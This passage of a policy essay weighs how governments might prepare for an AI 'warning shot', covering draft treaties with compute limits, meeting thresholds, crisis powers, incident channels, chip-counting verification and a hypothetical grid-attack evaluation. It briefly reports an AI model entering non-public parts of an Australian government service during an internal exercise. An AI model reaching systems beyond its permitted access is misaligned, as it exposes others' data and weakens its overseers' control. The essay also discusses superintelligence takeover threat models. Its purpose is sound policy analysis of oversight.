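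An institution existed in ten of the eleven cases, so we can't tell from the table how much difference having one makes. An institution may still be necessary, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Wilkinson and colleagues improve on the five conditions here by asking whether the institution has legitimate authority. The WHO existed in 2020, but the two largest powers distrusted it. Their claim that harm should affect all major powers equally is less convincing. The financial crisis fits, but Chernobyl doesn't, because its fallout barely touched the United States.

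This comparison is not a statistical test. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. People remember these cases because they were dramatic, and whoever fills in the table already knows how each one ended. The ozone row also makes the shock look more important than it was, because states had planned the protocol before they heard of the ozone hole.

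An alarming test result that harms nobody would fall short on most of the conditions. Preparation can provide a text, an agreed procedure and some of the trust, but the condition of cross-border harm would remain unmet.

### Draft treaties

Governments can move faster if a draft agreement already exists. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were willing to agree. Wilkinson and colleagues want an AI agreement drafted in advance too. Governments would settle its scope, main duties and vocabulary now, write the rest as modules to suit different crises, and use existing bodies for enforcement where they can.

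Supporters of drafting an agreement in advance would postpone the most contentious questions, including the details of enforcement and who bears the burden. This makes a draft easier to start, but it may save less time than they hope, because a question of this kind has held up the Pandemic Agreement.

A detailed draft already exists for the most ambitious kind of agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute is a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require states to approve and monitor training above 10²².

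The limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model trained at the limit three years from now would match one trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations today. The draft therefore lets the parties change the numbers, and it restricts research into better algorithms.

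Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also accept that the political will does not exist. In 1986 the drafters of the nuclear notification convention could start from guidelines that governments had already accepted, but a nonprofit's text lacks that acceptance. A short convention on reporting AI incidents would be more realistic to prepare in advance.

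### Thresholds that call a meeting

A threshold can oblige governments to talk while leaving the decision to them, much like the asteroid network's 1% rule. The leaders of 21 countries asked for something similar for AI in September 2026. Banking has a stronger version. Since the financial crisis, supervisors have scored the largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a bank that scores above a set level must hold more capital and accept closer supervision.

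Methods for testing AI are less settled than those for bank accounting, so false alarms matter. If developers produce ten frontier models a year and a test wrongly flags 5% of them, there will be one false alarm every two years on average. Governments can tolerate that if crossing the threshold only calls a meeting. They probably can't if it stops a company from releasing a product, and they would soon come under pressure to raise the threshold.

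Mengesha proposes that everyone who would have to act should file a plan in advance. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps, such as two agencies that each expect the other to disconnect a runaway system. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own plan called for it could forfeit a bond.

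Companies have reason to resist because a published trigger takes away their freedom to decide case by case. Mengesha also concedes that some would file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out. But a registry could start in one country, or between two that trust each other, and others could join later if their procedures were compatible. Members would learn something about what the others intend to do even if the registry were incomplete.

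### Crisis powers for AI security institutes

AI security institutes mostly test and advise. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving them a formal role in emergencies and giving governments powers that take effect under preset conditions. A government could then quickly demand data from a company, restrict a system for a limited time and alert other countries, subject to scrutiny and review by the courts. Without such powers, governments improvise, as the United States did with its export order of June 2026.

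Stronger powers could reduce the institutes' access to models, because developers often grant it voluntarily and may stop if a bad result can block a release. Legislators could make access compulsory, but a British law would have limited force over an unreleased model in California. A government could also use emergency powers against a company it disliked, as some people suspected in June.

Money is another difficulty. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, while Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The institutes also answer to different governments. Wilkinson and colleagues think joint response teams are most feasible among allies, which would leave out China.

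### Incident reports and channels between rivals

The planned channel between the United States and China could become the most useful of these preparations, but much of it is still missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it. The governments also use different names for the subject. If "super intelligence" means only the most advanced systems, they may expect warnings about different things.

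A channel between two countries also leaves out every other country. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An alert between the United States and China would not have reached Australia. A wider agreement could follow the nuclear notification convention by requiring a warning to any state that an incident may affect.

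Any warning tells the recipient something about what the sender's models can do. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who similarly argues for starting with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips and could build trust. But if they start with easy subjects, both governments can report progress for years without reaching the hard ones.

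### Verification

States won't accept binding limits if they can't check that their rivals are keeping them. Scher and colleagues propose checking mainly by counting chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones and the supply chain is concentrated. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones as companies made them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

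Restrictions on research would be much harder to verify, since developing a new algorithm doesn't require a building full of equipment. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to verify them. Wilkinson and colleagues also believe China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. Counting chips may be more acceptable than inspecting models, but inspectors who check what the chips are doing would still get close to this confidential information.

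Governments could develop and test verification methods at a few data centres before they agree on any limit. When the opportunity for an agreement comes, negotiators will probably have to leave out whatever nobody can verify by then, as the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions.

### One finding, followed twice

To illustrate, suppose that in spring 2027 Britain's AI Security Institute tests an unreleased American model and finds that the model can attack a simulated power grid without human help.

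Under today's arrangements, the institute tells the developer and British ministers on day 1. The developer replies that a real grid has better defences. Around day 20 the American institute repeats the test with different tools and gets a weaker result, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement. Britain informs a few close allies. On day 35 a newspaper publishes the story, and the Chinese government learns from it that an American company may have a weapon against power grids. Britain holds the G20 presidency and can propose a meeting, but nobody has to attend, and the US government says it is already handling the matter. By day 90 several governments have signed a statement, the United States has restricted foreign access to the model, and the developer has released it at home with new safeguards.

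Now suppose a group of states including the United States and China had agreed on a standard test, on contact points, and on a duty to meet once institutes in two countries confirm a dangerous result. The British institute informs its American counterpart on day 2, and the American institute uses a crisis power to delay the model's release for 90 days. By day 15 it has repeated the test with the same tools and got the same result. Every contact point, including Beijing's, receives a notice describing the type of attack but not the method. China may distrust a finding by two allies, so an institute in a third country, perhaps Singapore, also runs the test. The states meet on day 30. By day 90 they can adopt a notification agreement from an existing draft and promise to run the same test on their own companies' models. By then, grid operators have had more than two months to strengthen their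 defences.

Even the well-prepared states could not start verified limits on training within 90 days unless they already had inspectors and a register of chips. The second version also assumes that Washington and Beijing accepted the test, the duty to meet and the delay during a quiet period. Getting them to agree when neither felt much pressure to do so may be harder than anything that happens after day 1.

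### Should anyone count on a warning?

Leicht thinks a strategy that depends on a wake-up call is a gamble. As safeguards improve, amateurs may cause few small harms, and the first serious harm may come from a determined group that does far more damage. A shock could also draw attention to the wrong problem. If a deepfake set off a market panic, for example, governments might regulate fake videos and think they had dealt with AI. Leicht compares this with France's Maginot Line, which the German army went around in 1940. Leicht would put more effort into showing quickly that AI caused a harm, and into alliances with groups such as unions and AI ethicists, whose issues may be the ones that make the headlines.

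The June export order partly counters Leicht's doubts about near-misses, but it was brief and unilateral, so it hardly supports a plan that relies on near-misses.

Some campaigners object to hoping for a disaster. They consider it callous, since their work is meant to prevent deaths, and they fear it gives people an excuse to put off the slow work of persuasion. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that crises are not desirable and call their own approach "explicitly second-best". The objection also applies less to test results than to other warnings, because an evaluation can reveal a danger before anyone has been hurt.

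Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that society is ready to use a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement from August 2025, they argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a second chance. Any warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame it on misuse or say that a smarter model would fix the problem. They add that engineers traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, whereas AI developers retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what went wrong inside it.

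Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. Governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though the virus may have leaked from a laboratory, few scientists do such work, and a ban would have done little harm. This is a strong example, though they concede in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research. They also described the world's response to earlier AI warnings as a collective shrug. That was fair in August 2025. Governments have since responded to Mythos and the July break-in with briefings, statements and a promised channel, but the description still largely holds for limits, which matter most to Yudkowsky and Soares.

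*Will there be warning shots?* still supports preparation. It cites the invasion of Iraq as a precedent and calls for people in governments who are ready to use a shock in the same way to win a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would start pressing for a halt now, while Wilkinson and colleagues assume that binding limits must wait for a crisis. The choice between these approaches affects which preparations should be funded first. Incident reporting would have helped Hugging Face in July whether or not anyone regarded the break-in as a warning, but a draft treaty on superintelligence has little practical effect until governments want one.
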